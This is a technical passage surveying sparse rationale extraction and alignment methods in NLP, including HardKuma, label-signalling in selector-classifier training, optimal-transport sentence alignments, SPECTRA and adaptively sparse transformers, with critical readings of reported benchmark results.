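A word with the distribution above contributes 0.843 to this sum. The expected number of breaks has a similar formula. Both are smooth functions of $a$ and $b$, so the penalties always provide a gradient, even when clipping blocks the gradient from the prediction error.

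Lei and colleagues had to choose $\lambda_1$, train the model and then see how much text it kept. Bastings and colleagues instead set a target rate $r$ and let training adjust the penalty, a technique called Lagrangian relaxation:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\phi,\theta}\ \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\,(R - r)$$

Here $R$ is the expected share of words kept, and $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters. The penalty on each kept word grows with $\lambda$, which rises while the model keeps too much text and falls when it keeps too little. Bastings and colleagues tried the same technique with the REINFORCE model, but training became unstable and the selector sometimes kept every word.

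At test time the model is deterministic. For each word it takes the most probable of three outcomes: 0, 1 or a value in between. In the last case it uses the mean of the unstretched Kumaraswamy distribution, which is 0.533 for $a = b = 0.5$. The classifier would then receive the word's vector scaled to about half, which a list of the selected words doesn't show.

### Results on beer reviews

In about 1,000 reviews, human annotators had marked which aspect each sentence describes. Precision is the percentage of selected words that are in a sentence about the right aspect. For the attention baseline, Lei and colleagues selected the words with the largest weights in a soft-attention model.

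| Precision (%) | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention, top words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Recurrent selector, Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| The same model, retrained by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |
| Share of text selected | 13–14 | 7 | 7 |

HardKuma improves on the REINFORCE selector most clearly for palate, by more than nine points. At these selection rates, a rationale has about 19 words for look and 10 for smell or palate.

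Two features of the evaluation raise the precision figures. The annotation covers whole sentences, so a comma or a "the" counts as correct if it is in the right sentence. The training data also made the task easier. Ratings for different aspects of the same beer have an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict the look rating partly from words about smell. Lei and colleagues removed much of this overlap by training on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings diverged. Precision also measures how plausible the selected words are as an explanation, rather than how faithfully they reflect the model's computation.

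Reading only selected words reduces accuracy slightly on this task, but neither paper gives a figure for the loss. With the full text, the mean squared error was 0.0087 for Lei and colleagues and 0.0088 in the later replication, or a typical error of just under half a star. Both papers plot the selecting models' error against the share of text kept. Lei and colleagues' model came close to the full-text error with few words. In Bastings and colleagues' plot, the full-text model has the lowest error. HardKuma has a lower error than the REINFORCE model when both keep little text, but the gap narrows as they keep more.

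Dropping words might improve accuracy when most of a text is irrelevant. Lei and colleagues tested this on AskUbuntu, a forum for technical questions, where the task was to rank similar questions above unrelated ones. The model's ranking score was 53.0 out of 100 when it read the body of each question and 60.0 when it read only the title. A model that selected words scored 54.6 when it kept 11.6% of them and 55.6 when it kept 32.8%. But it could also select words from the title, which the body-only model never received, so its gain over the body-only model may come from the titles rather than from leaving out irrelevant words.

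### Results on sentiment and inference

In the five-way sentiment experiment, HardKuma was 1.6 points behind the full-text classifier on the test set. Bastings and colleagues write that it matches that classifier when reading around 40% of the text, but this is true only of the validation set.

The test collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, includes a sentiment label for each word, so Bastings and colleagues could check which words the selectors dropped. When the selectors kept about a quarter of the text, most of the words they dropped were neutral, and HardKuma dropped relatively more neutral words than the REINFORCE model. This is reassuring, but word labels ignore context, so a word like "not" may be neutral alone and still reverse the meaning of a sentence.

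Selecting words separately from each text makes less sense for natural language inference, where the answer depends on how the premise and the hypothesis relate. Bastings and colleagues therefore applied HardKuma to the links between the two sentences. Decomposable attention scores every pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word, and normally applies softmax to the rows and columns of the resulting matrix. In the modified model, each cell has its own HardKuma variable, so the weights in a row don't have to sum to one and can all be zero, which sparsemax doesn't allow.

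With a target of 10%, the trained model kept 8.5% of the links, or about 8 of the 98 links between a 14-word premise and a 7-word hypothesis. The one-point drop in accuracy on the test set is probably not an accident of that set, because the drop on the development set was almost the same (0.9 points). The experiment covers only one target rate, so it doesn't show how many links the model would need to match soft attention. The zeros remove only links, so a word without any can still affect the answer through its own vector, which decomposable attention passes to the later layers.

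### Signalling the answer through the selection

The selector and the classifier are trained together to make correct predictions from few words, but the training objective does not require those words to be evidence for the prediction. Because the selector reads the full text, it can predict the label itself and encode that label in its choice of words for the classifier.

Suppose that every review contains both full stops and commas, so the presence of either doesn't help predict the rating. The selector keeps a full stop in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, and a comma in all the others. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a classifier that predicts "positive" when it receives a full stop will be right 90% of the time. Training then makes this punctuation code more reliable, because correct predictions reinforce the selector's choices. The rationale is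 faithful in the narrow sense that the classifier used only the full stop, but it doesn't explain the rating, which the selector inferred from words it didn't pass on.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, which they say they cherry-picked. A model of Lei and colleagues' design selected only a full stop from a review that rated a beer's look as positive, yet predicted the right label. They also argue that such codes can arise by accident. In one experiment, they trained a selector to keep 10% of the text, with no reward for accurate predictions. They then trained a classifier on these essentially random fragments, and it reached about 95% accuracy. A classifier trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little usable sentiment.

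This experiment shows that a classifier readily learns from meaningless patterns, but it does not show a working code. The classifier reached 95% accuracy on the training data but did much worse on the validation set, so it had largely memorised the fragments. The 58% may also be too low, because it comes from a classifier trained only on full reviews.

In a second experiment, Liu, Niu and colleagues tested for codes directly. They trained an attacker, a second selector, to pick words from a review that make the classifier give the wrong label. If the classifier has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The attacks often succeeded against Lei and colleagues' design. Some of these successes could occur without a code, since a negative review may contain a sincere compliment, and a classifier given only the compliment should answer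 "positive".

Their remedy uses the same attacker during training and teaches the classifier to give both labels equal probability on the text the attacker selects. The attacker's success rate then fell to around 50%, close to chance. On beer reviews rated for look, with about 10% of the text kept, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.8%, and overlap with the words that people had marked rose from 48.8 to 57.8 F1. All the text experiments used a single random seed, but overlap was higher than with Lei and colleagues' design in all nine beer settings.

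An earlier remedy focuses on the words left out. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) lists three criteria that such methods try to meet. The rationale should be sufficient for the right prediction, consist of short, connected passages, and be comprehensive, meaning that no one could infer the label from the remaining words. A rationale consisting only of a full stop fails the last criterion badly, because all the real evidence is in the remaining words.

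In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues (2019) built the criterion into training by adding a third network, trained to predict the label from the dropped words. They trained the selector to make this network fail, so the selector must move the evidence into the rationale. They also had the selector predict the label and use that prediction when choosing words, because it is hard to choose words that justify a label without first predicting it.

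With the third network, the selector no longer benefits from choosing only a full stop as the rationale, but it could still include all the real evidence and add a full stop as a signal. The explicit prediction may even make signalling easier, since the selector now has an answer to encode. Liu, Niu and colleagues cite 2022 work arguing that some of these methods cannot guarantee that the problem won't occur.

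Jacovi and Goldberg returned to the question in 2021 and argued that such rationales mislead because people read them as the evidence behind a decision, while the selector may already have made the decision. They proposed a different order. The model first predicts from the full text, then selects words that support its prediction, and finally checks that those words alone lead to the same label. This is more open about where the decision takes place, but the first prediction can draw on every word, so the guarantee about dropped words is gone. (Methods that learn a mask for a frozen model also avoid joint training, because the classifier can't adapt to the selector's habits.)

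HardKuma's selector could also, in principle, signal a label to the classifier, for example by passing the same word at strength 0.3 for "negative" and 0.8 for "positive". The classifier also receives dropped words as vectors of zeros, which reveal how many words were dropped and where. Bastings and colleagues didn't test for such codes.

Signalling also makes the loss of accuracy a less reliable measure. A selector that passes on the answer perfectly would lose no accuracy compared with a full-text model, but its rationales would be worthless. On hotel reviews rated for service, Liu, Niu and colleagues report that Lei and colleagues' design reached 97.5% accuracy, but its overlap with human-marked words had an F1 of only 33.5. Their remedy raised the F1 to 47.1 and lowered accuracy by half a point.

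### Rationales from pretrained encoders

The experiments of 2016 and 2019 used small recurrent networks trained from scratch. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a pretrained encoder such as BERT, a transformer from 2018, selected worse words, even though it produces better representations of text. On beer reviews rated for smell, Lei and colleagues' design reached an F1 of 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent encoder, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT.

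They also counted outright failures, in which the label was right but the rationale recovered at most a fifth of the human-marked words and consisted largely of punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". With BERT, 47.7% of test reviews failed when "largely" meant at least 30% of the rationale, and 12.4% failed when it meant at least half. Ordinary English would often meet the 30% threshold, so the stricter one is more informative. The recurrent encoder failed less often.

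Yuan and colleagues blame the way BERT mixes information between words. Every layer adds information from the other words to each word's vector, and by the last layer the vectors are much more alike, so a selector that uses them has difficulty distinguishing a meaningful word from the comma beside it. In three families of pretrained models, the spread between the word vectors of a sentence was much smaller in the final layer than in earlier ones.

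Yuan and colleagues divided BERT in two. The first seven of its twelve layers select the words, with the sixth and seventh removing words in stages, and the last five make the prediction. During training, the last five layers also predict from the full text, which discourages them from relying on a poor rationale. This design raised F1 considerably, but it may weaken the guarantee that the prediction doesn't use dropped words. Yuan and colleagues describe the classifier's input as the selected words, but when it predicts from the full text, its input is vectors computed by the lower layers. If the selected words are also passed on as such vectors, each vector already contains information about words that the selector dropped.

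Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, argue that the training objective has a different weakness. Once a rationale contains most of the evidence, adding the rest hardly improves the prediction, so the selector gets little gradient to guide it to the remaining words. They tested this by replacing some of the human-marked words with random words from the same review. Accuracy rose more slowly once over 60% of the marked words were in place.

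Their selector is trained to maximise the norm (length) of the vector that the classifier's encoder computes from the rationale, rather than predictive accuracy, on the theory that a network responds weakly to input it hasn't learned to use. Removing the label from the selector's objective should also remove its direct incentive to signal the label.

Later work sorts the ratings into two classes, positive and negative, and reports accuracy instead of squared error. The following scores are for BERT models that keep about 10% of each beer review. The shared-encoder model, from 2022, uses the same encoder for the selector and the classifier.

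| Model | Look: accuracy | Look: F1 | Smell: accuracy | Smell: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 91.5 | 25.2 | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| Shared encoder | 93.5 | 31.8 | 88.0 | 39.5 |
| Norm objective (Liu, Deng and colleagues) | 93.5 | 49.9 | 91.0 | 57.6 |
| Divided BERT (Yuan and colleagues) | 98.2 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 64.0 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to rationale quality. For look, the shared encoder and the norm objective are equally accurate, but their overlap with human-marked words differs by 18 points. For smell, the model with the best rationales is 5.5 points less accurate than the model with the second-best rationales. The scores in the first two rows come from an earlier paper, so part of the improvement in the last two rows could be due to better tuning.

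These rows don't show how much accuracy is lost by selecting words, because all four models do so and the comparison lacks BERT with the full text. Yuan and colleagues' results at different selection rates offer an indirect estimate. As the share of text selected rose from about 10% to 30%, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.5% for look, stayed at about 93% for smell and fell from 92.6% to 90.1% for palate. If withholding words greatly reduced accuracy on this task, tripling the text should have helped more.

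Even these figures depend on the experimental setup. When Yuan and colleagues compare their method with other BERT models, it scores 98.2% for "look" while selecting 10% of the text. When they compare it with recurrent models, it scores 85.6% while selecting almost the same share. They took the two setups from different earlier papers, which may explain the gap of more than 12 points. A gap that large could hide an accuracy loss of one or two points.

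Training the two networks together also remains difficult. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes how the selector needs the classifier's guidance to find important words, while the classifier can learn only from the words the selector passes on. The paper addresses this with distillation, in which a small selecting model based on BERT Mini learns from a larger one based on standard BERT, as well as from the labels. In one example, the small model misclassified a film review because the reviewer had criticised a television adaptation of the film, but it classified the review correctly after distillation.

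## Sparse alignments between two texts

Text matching means deciding how two texts relate, such as whether a new forum question repeats an old one or whether a source supports a claim. A model that selects words from each text separately might highlight "battery" and "screen" in one post and "display" and "charger" in another. A reader can't tell whether it compared "battery" with "charger" or with "display". It may also pick unrelated passages from the two texts. Swanson and colleagues therefore built a model that jointly chooses the passages and the links between them.

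### Moving mass between sentences

Their model splits each text into spans, usually sentences, and an encoder turns each sentence into a vector without reading the others. Every pair of sentences then gets a cost, usually one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so similar sentences are cheap to link. Here are invented costs for two short forum posts, A and B:

| | B1: Hello everyone. | B2: My laptop keeps losing wifi. | B3: It began after an update. | B4: Any ideas? |
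|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: My wireless connection drops. | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A2: I upgraded Ubuntu yesterday. | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Optimal transport is the problem of moving mass from one set of points to another as cheaply as possible. Sentence $i$ of post A starts with an amount $a_i$, sentence $j$ of post B must receive an amount $b_j$, and both sets of amounts sum to one. If $P_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from $i$ to $j$, the problem is

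$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

The matrix $P$ is the alignment. In the example, A1 and A2 each start with half of the mass, and each sentence of post B receives a quarter. The plan with the lowest total cost, 0.475, links A1 to B2 and B4, and A2 to B3 and B1. Two of these links make sense, and the other two exist only because "Hello everyone" and "Any ideas?" must also receive a quarter each.

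With $n$ spans in one text and $m$ in the other, some optimal plan always has at most $n + m - 1$ links. Suppose the links of an optimal plan form a loop, such as A1–B1–A2–B2–A1. Adding a little mass to every other link in the loop and taking the same amount from the rest leaves each span's total unchanged. Either this shift or its reverse doesn't raise the cost, so it can continue until a link reaches zero and the loop breaks. Repeating this removes every loop, and a network of $n + m$ points without loops has at most $n + m - 1$ links. Two news articles of 31 sentences each therefore need at most 61 of the 961 possible links.

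### The Sinkhorn iterations

Exact solvers for this problem are slow, and their output jumps from one plan to another as the costs change. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, subtracted an entropy term, $\epsilon H(P)$, from the cost. The solution then has the form $P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$, and a short loop finds it:

1. Compute $K_{ij} = \exp(-C_{ij}/\epsilon)$ and set every $v_j$ to 1.
2. Rescale the rows to the right totals, with $u_i = a_i / \sum_j K_{ij} v_j$.
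3. Rescale the columns, with $v_j = b_j / \sum_i K_{ij} u_i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns both have the right totals.

Each step is ordinary arithmetic, so we can backpropagate through the whole loop. But Blondel, Seguy and Rolet (2017), in *Smooth and Sparse Optimal Transport*, point out that the entropy term keeps every entry of $P$ above zero, much as it does in softmax. Suppose post B consisted only of B2 and B3, each receiving a half. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the two sensible links get 0.366 each and the two wrong ones get 0.134 each. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the wrong links shrink to 0.003, and with $\epsilon = 0.01$, to about $10^{-22}$.

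Swanson and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ in stages to 0.0001 and called a link active if it exceeded $0.01/(nm)$. Their alignments have no exact zeros in theory, but at this $\epsilon$ most unwanted links are too small for a computer to represent. Small changes in the costs then rarely change the plan, so the training signal presumably reaches the encoder mainly through the costs and the vectors of the linked spans.

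According to *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), the plan approaches the optimal plan with the highest entropy as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so two alignments tied for the lowest cost would still blend. Swanson and colleagues prove that adding tiny random amounts to the costs removes such ties, though they almost never needed to do this.

Blondel and colleagues replaced the entropy with a squared norm, which gives exact zeros. Each entry of the plan becomes $\max(0, \alpha_i + \beta_j - C_{ij})/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are set so that the rows and columns have the required totals. Sparsemax uses the same kind of thresholding. Another option is to remove links from a blurred plan afterwards. *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport* (2026) does this for paragraphs of two financial texts, keeping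 a link only if each paragraph is among the other's most likely partners.

### Replica points and dummy points

Plain transport still leaves too many links to read, so Swanson and colleagues add extra points before solving the problem. A replica is a copy of a sentence, which lets that sentence have another link. A dummy is a blank point that any sentence can link to at zero cost, and the model discards these links afterwards. Once both sides have the same number of points with equal mass, a theorem by Birkhoff guarantees an optimal plan that pairs each point with exactly one point on the other side.

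For a one-to-$k$ alignment, each sentence in the shorter text gets $k$ copies, and $m - kn$ dummies bring the total to $m$. With $k = 1$, post A has two sentences and two dummies. The dummies match B1 and B4, which leaves the pairs A1–B2 and A2–B3.

The relaxed one-to-$k$ alignment also gives each original point its own dummy. A dummy link has zero cost, so the model links two sentences only if the cost of that link is negative. To allow negative costs, the model uses negative cosine similarity as the cost. All similarities in the example are positive, so the model keeps both links. If A2 had a negative similarity to every sentence in post B, the model would link it to a dummy.

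An exact-$k$ alignment adds $m - k$ dummies to the shorter text and $n - k$ to the longer one. With $k = 1$, three sentences of post B and one sentence of post A match dummies, leaving the pair A1–B2. The costs must be positive here, so that matching a sentence to a dummy has a lower cost than matching it to another sentence.

| Method | Points on each side | Links in the example | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
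| Soft attention | 2 and 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Plain transport | 2 and 4 | 4 | 5 |
| One-to-one | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One-to-two | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Relaxed one-to-one | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Relaxed one-to-two | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Exact-1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact-2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

### Results on document ranking

In two of the four test datasets, the task is to rank similar documents above dissimilar ones. StackExchange contains technical forum posts averaging 3.7 sentences, and MultiNews contains news articles averaging 31 sentences. The model scores each pair by its total transport cost, so a reader can see how much each link contributes. In the one-to-one example, A2–B3 contributes twice as much as A1–B2.

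The baseline is decomposable attention with the same encoder, using softmax or sparsemax. Precision at 1 is the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked document is a correct match. All scores are averages over three runs.

| | StackExchange: precision at 1 | Active links | MultiNews: precision at 1 | Active links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 88.0 | 23 | 96.3 | 637 |
| Sparsemax attention | 88.3 | 19 | 97.1 | 330 |
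| Plain transport | 86.1 | 8 | 97.2 | 48 |
| One-to-one | 83.9 | 4 | 96.8 | 19 |
| Relaxed one-to-one | 81.8 | 3 | 94.1 | 19 |
| Exact-$k$ ($k$ = 2 and 6) | 87.8 | 2 | 96.6 | 6 |

Swanson and colleagues claim that their models preserve accuracy compared with strong attention baselines. Their results mostly support this for exact-$k$, which lost 0.2 points to soft attention on StackExchange and gained 0.3 on MultiNews, with about a hundredth of the links. Its area under the curve, which measures the whole ranking, was 1.4 points lower on MultiNews. On StackExchange, the one-to-one alignment lost 4.1 points and the relaxed version lost 6.2, so the claim does not hold for either there.

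One-to-one alignment has to link every sentence in the shorter post, even greetings, which may be why it did worse than exact-2. But the relaxed version can leave sentences unlinked and did even worse, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Results on inference and reading comprehension

The other two datasets come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark in which people marked the evidence for each answer. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI come from SNLI, and each span is a word. In MultiRC, the task is to classify an answer to a question about a passage as true or false. On these tasks the model uses the alignment as a mask, averages the vectors that the mask selects, and passes the average to a shallow network.

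To test whether the predictions depend on the alignment, Swanson and colleagues kept only the active links and masked all other input. The results on e-SNLI were as follows, where overlap is the F1 between the selected words and the human-marked ones:

| | Accuracy, all weights | Accuracy, active links only | Words selected (%) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 82.1 | 76.3 | 37.9 | 32.2 |
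| Sparsemax attention | 75.0 | 63.5 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| Relaxed one-to-one | – | 82.4 | 69.1 | 34.6 |
| Exact-4 | – | 81.4 | 38.7 | 35.4 |
| Exact-3 | – | 81.3 | 29.6 | 39.8 |
| Exact-2 | – | 81.3 | 21.6 | 27.8 |

With active links only, exact-4 beats soft attention by about five points while selecting a similar share of the words. This shows that the strongest attention weights are a poor summary of what the soft model used. It doesn't show that transport is more accurate, because the soft model wasn't trained to work without its small weights. The accuracy cost should be measured against the 82.1% that soft attention reaches with all its weights. Against that baseline, exact-$k$ loses 0.7 or 0.8 points, and relaxed one-to-one gains 0.3 but selects over two thirds of the words.

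The score for sparsemax attention also fell by 11.5 points in this test, although removing links of zero weight can't change anything by itself. The threshold may have removed small non-zero weights as well. The test also masks the vectors of unlinked words, which decomposable attention normally passes on.

The e-SNLI baselines are weak. Exact-$k$ comes close to the soft-attention baseline, but that baseline is several points below what the architecture can do. In Bastings and colleagues' experiment on SNLI, decomposable attention reached 86.5% with softmax and 85.5% with HardKuma. The sparsemax baseline is seven points below soft attention and may not have trained well, since earlier comparisons on SNLI found hardly any difference between the two.

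On MultiRC, soft attention scored a task F1 of 62.6, and the transport models scored 62.0 to 62.5. With a recurrent encoder instead of the pretrained RoBERTa, the transport models scored 0.4 to 1.9 points below soft attention. A model based on Lei and colleagues' design, trained for *ERASER*, scored 64.8, but its rationales had no overlap with the human-marked evidence. The transport models' overlap was between 32 and 37, compared with about 17 to 21 for the attention models.

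We can learn little about the links from these overlap scores, because the annotators marked evidence in each text separately. A small study on StackExchange assessed the links more directly by having eight people rate 270 sets of linked sentences from exact-2 and two attention models. They found the attention models' links more relevant but also more redundant. They gave exact-2 the best overall score, though their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

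Training exact-2 on the human-marked evidence as well as the labels raised its overlap on MultiRC from 34.7 to 51.3 but lowered its task F1 from 62.5 to 61.0. *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction* (2022) goes further by treating human-made links between sentences as noisy data and learning transport costs whose optimal plan fits them.

How much an alignment explains depends on how the aligned vectors are computed. In the ranking models, the encoder processes each sentence separately, so an unlinked sentence doesn't affect the vectors of linked ones. On e-SNLI, as in the sparsemax experiment, an unlinked word can still affect the answer through its neighbours' vectors. In both cases, a neural encoder produces the alignment costs without showing why two spans are scored as similar. The Sinkhorn loop also takes time. On StackExchange, training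 took 3.3 times as long as with attention, and inference took 1.6 times as long.

### Selection under a budget

Transport costs apply to one link at a time, so they can't give extra weight to selections that keep neighbouring words together. *SparseMAP* (2018) makes this possible by generalising sparsemax, which projects scores onto a simplex whose corners each select a single word. SparseMAP instead projects the scores onto a shape whose corners are whole structures, such as all permitted matchings between two sentences, and returns a weighted average of a few of them. In ESIM, a recurrent model for natural language inference, this matching reached 86.05% accuracy on SNLI with 15% of the links above zero, compared with 86.52% for softmax with all links above zero.

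SparseMAP needs an algorithm that finds the best complete structure, and for many combinations of constraints there is no fast one. *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020) splits the problem into smaller ones, each with a simple constraint such as "at most one link in this column" or "at most $B$ links in total". It solves these separately and averages the answers, repeating until they agree.

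Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, used this method to select rationales. A selector gives each word a score $s_i$, and the mask $z$ solves

$$\max_{0 \le z_i \le 1} \; \sum_i s_i z_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i z_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i \le B$$

The full version adds a reward for keeping neighbouring words. For the earlier example "The soup was cold", with scores 0, 2.4, 0 and 3, a budget of 1 gives the mask (0, 0.2, 0, 0.8), as sparsemax does. A budget of 2 gives (0, 1, 0, 1), so "soup" and "cold" both pass at full strength. A budget of 3 gives the same mask as a budget of 2, because the budget is only an upper limit. At test time SPECTRA divides the scores by a very small number, which pushes the mask towards zeros and ones.

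This selection involves no sampling, so the gradients are exact. Guerreiro and Martins compared it with selectors that sample during training, running five seeds of each. All the models had 1.8 million trainable parameters, which removes the difference in size that weakened Treviso and Martins's comparison. The first three columns are F1 scores averaged over the classes, and the beer column is squared error:

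| | SST (sentiment) | IMDB | Hotels | Beer error | Overlap: beer | Overlap: hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.019 | – | – |
| REINFORCE, top words | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.018 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| HardKuma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.019 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.019 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.017 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

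SPECTRA lost three points to the full-text classifier on SST, none on IMDB, and gained four on the hotel reviews, though that test set has only 200 reviews. (HardKuma's IMDB average lies outside its printed range, probably because of a swap with another column, so its true score may be 0.90.)

SPECTRA's clearer advantage is stability across random seeds. On IMDB, it scored from 0.89 to 0.90, while the REINFORCE selector scored from 0.72 to 0.88. On beer reviews, HardKuma's overlap with human-marked words ranged from 0 to 0.90, because with some seeds it selected no words. Its best run was still far better than SPECTRA's best, which scored 0.68. The human annotations cover whole sentences, which favours any method that keeps neighbouring words together.

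Varying the budget also shows how much text a task needs. In single runs, SPECTRA scored 0.891 on IMDB with 2% of each review, or about six words. On SST, whose texts are much shorter, 2% gave only 0.578, and the score levelled off at about 0.80 once the budget reached 10%.

### Links that the model can't bypass

Guerreiro and Martins also applied the method to links between premise and hypothesis, using an architecture based on ESIM. In its ordinary form, the later layers receive each premise word's own vector as well as the information from its links, so the model can partly ignore the alignment. They therefore built a restricted form in which the premise reaches the later layers only through the links. The table gives F1 scores over three seeds on SNLI and on MultiNLI, which has longer premises:

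| | SNLI: ordinary | SNLI: restricted | MultiNLI: ordinary | MultiNLI: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with soft attention | 0.86 | – | 0.74 | – |
| At most one link per word | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Budget of 4 or 6 links in total | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

In the ordinary form, sparse links lower accuracy by at most a point. In the restricted form with a budget, they lower it by four points on SNLI and six on MultiNLI, compared with soft attention. Scores vary by only about a point across the three seeds, so these losses are unlikely to be chance. Part of the accuracy in the ordinary form evidently came from information that bypassed the links.

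Guerreiro and Martins classify Swanson and colleagues' e-SNLI models as ordinary because, in their reading, those models also combine the alignment with the encoded premise. Swanson and colleagues say their models predict from only the selected text, and exact-4 reached 81.4% with everything else masked, which supports their description. The two sets of scores come from different code and baselines, so they don't show which selection method is more accurate.

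On SNLI, each training epoch took about twice as long as with ESIM, and on MultiNLI it took two to three times as long. On IMDB, selecting words with SPECTRA took five times as long as with sparsemax.

Guerreiro and Martins also tested what the links reveal about a model's reasoning, using HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume entailment whenever the words overlap, as in "The senator thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the senator". A model trained on MultiNLI got at most 1.2% of the non-entailment cases right in each category. A model trained on MultiNLI plus 30,000 examples like those in HANS got practically all of them right. The links were similar in both models. The extra training had changed how the later layers used them, so a reader could not have told from the alignment alone which model would answer correctly.

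## Transformers with sparse attention in every layer

Most of the models described so far explain a prediction through one attention layer or one selection step, so a reader has one list of weights or one grid of links to inspect. A transformer has many lists because each layer contains several attention functions, called heads, each with its own learned parameters, and every head computes a list of weights for every word.

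In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins trained translation transformers with a six-layer encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the translation. Each encoder layer has eight heads that let source words attend to one another. Each decoder layer has eight heads that attend to the translation so far and eight that attend to the source, which brings the total to 144 heads. For a source sentence of 24 tokens, each of the 48 encoder heads produces a 24-by-24 grid of 576 weights.

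The layers also build on one another. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one head updates the vector $v_i$ at position $i$ to

$$u_i = v_i + \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$. A small network then transforms $u_i$ and passes it to the next layer. If $p_{ij}$ is zero, this head has no direct link from $j$ to $i$ in this layer. Word $j$ can still reach position $i$ through another head, or in two steps through a third word. If "cold" takes in "soup" in the first layer and the output attends only to "cold" in the second, "soup" has still influenced the output.

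Vasylenko and colleagues describe how sparsity reduces the number of these routes. With $n$ tokens and $L$ layers, the number of routes into a position grows as $n^L$ under softmax, but only as $s^L$ if each position attends to $s$ tokens. For 24 tokens, six layers and one head per layer, that is about 191 million routes under softmax and 729 when $s = 3$. Using eight heads per layer reverses much of this reduction. If each head picked 3 of the 24 tokens at random, about two thirds of all pairs would be directly linked in each layer, and after two layers practically every token could influence every position. Real heads don't choose at random and often overlap, so this estimate overstates the mixing, but a zero in one head still doesn't show that the model ignored the token.

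### A learned alpha for each head

Peters and colleagues had tuned entmax's alpha by hand, which is impractical for 144 heads. Correia, Niculae and Martins let training set it. Each head has one extra parameter $a$, and its alpha is $1 + \text{sigmoid}(a)$, which always lies between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax). Gradient training needs to know how each weight responds to alpha, and they derived a formula for it:

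$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\left(\frac{p_i - q_i}{\alpha-1} - p_i \log p_i - q_i H\right)$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the weights, and $q_i$ is $p_i^{2-\alpha}$ divided by the sum of that term over all words with non-zero weight. In the earlier example with scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, an alpha of 1.5 gives weights of 0.529, 0.394 and 0.077, and the formula gives slopes of 0.20, 0.08 and −0.28. Raising alpha to 1.6 therefore lowers the third word's weight by about 0.03, and most of that weight goes to the first word.

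The alphas started at random values. Most fell early in training, and some rose again after about 1,000 steps. One encoder head's alpha fell to about 1.3 before ending near 2. By the end, the encoder heads formed two clusters, one close to sparsemax and one between softmax and 1.5-entmax, while the decoder heads formed a single cluster. Many heads still gave every word some weight, so learning alpha did not make the whole model sparse. Correia, Niculae and Martins suggest that the decoder needs denser attention over its own output because only the words already written are available.

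### Translation accuracy

They trained on four language pairs and changed nothing but the attention function. The scores are BLEU:

| Direction | Sentence pairs | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 200,000 | 29.79 | 29.83 | 29.90 |
| Japanese to English | 300,000 | 21.57 | 22.13 | 21.74 |
| Romanian to English | 600,000 | 32.70 | 33.10 | 32.89 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 26.02 | 25.89 | 26.93 |

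The learned alpha beat softmax in all four directions, though by less than 0.2 points in three of them. The table has one score per model and no spread between seeds. The recurrent translation models of Peters and colleagues varied by 0.06 to 0.37 points over three runs, depending on the direction and the function. Only the 0.91-point gain for English to German is well above that range. A fixed alpha of 1.5 did better than the learned one for Japanese and Romanian, so there is little evidence that learning alpha improves accuracy, but there is also no sign of lost accuracy compared with softmax.

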